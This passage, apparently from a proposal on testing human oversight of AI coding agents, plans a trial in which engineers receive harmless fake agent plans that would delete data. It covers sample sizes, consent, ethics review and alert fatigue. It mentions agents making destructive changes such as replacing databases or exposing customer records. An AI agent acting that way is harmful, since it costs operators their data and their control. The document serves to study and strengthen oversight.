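A real trial would need more people. If a fifth of the engineers change jobs or stop using agents before the test, each group needs to start with 99 people instead of 79. Colleagues also talk, so it may be better to assign whole teams to one group or the other. But teammates tend to behave alike, so each adds less independent evidence. With teams of eight and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the trial needs 35% more people, or 107 per group, before allowing for anyone who leaves.

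Few companies could manage this for the rare error, but several could pool their results if they used the same exercise and fake plans. Hardly anyone could test the fourth level directly. If 2% of teams lose important data in a year and the game halves that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 teams in each group for a full year.

### Consent and the limits of planted tests

The test works only if people don't know when it is coming, but they can still agree to it in advance. The company could tell all the engineers that they may receive harmless test plans in the next three months, and explain everything afterwards. This warning would probably make both groups more careful at first, which is one reason to wait six weeks.

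Consent means less when an employer asks for it. An outside ethics committee should review the plan, and engineers should be able to decline without giving a reason. Managers should see only group totals, so that no one loses a promotion for failing a planted test.

An engineer who spots the fake deletion may wake a colleague or shut down the agent, so somebody has to be ready to explain straight away that it was a test. If people know that some warnings are fake, they may dismiss a real one as another test. Two fake plans in three months probably won't have that effect, but a monthly programme might. The organisers also need to check that the fake plan can't run, given what happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

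Even a well-run trial would test only the kind of danger planted in it. An engineer who has learned to notice when a plan replaces a database may still approve one that makes customer records public. It may also be unclear why someone held a plan, since some people will hold one simply because it is long. The researchers could ask for a one-line explanation whenever anyone holds a plan, if the company already does this. Otherwise, the question might give the test away.

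Engineers who let their agents act without asking would never see the planted plans. For them, the researchers could check six weeks after the training how many people in each group had turned on deletion protection, tested a backup or removed an agent's access to production. This measures behaviour at work without deception, though the company would still need to tell people that it was checking. It could repeat the check a year later to see whether the safeguards were still on.
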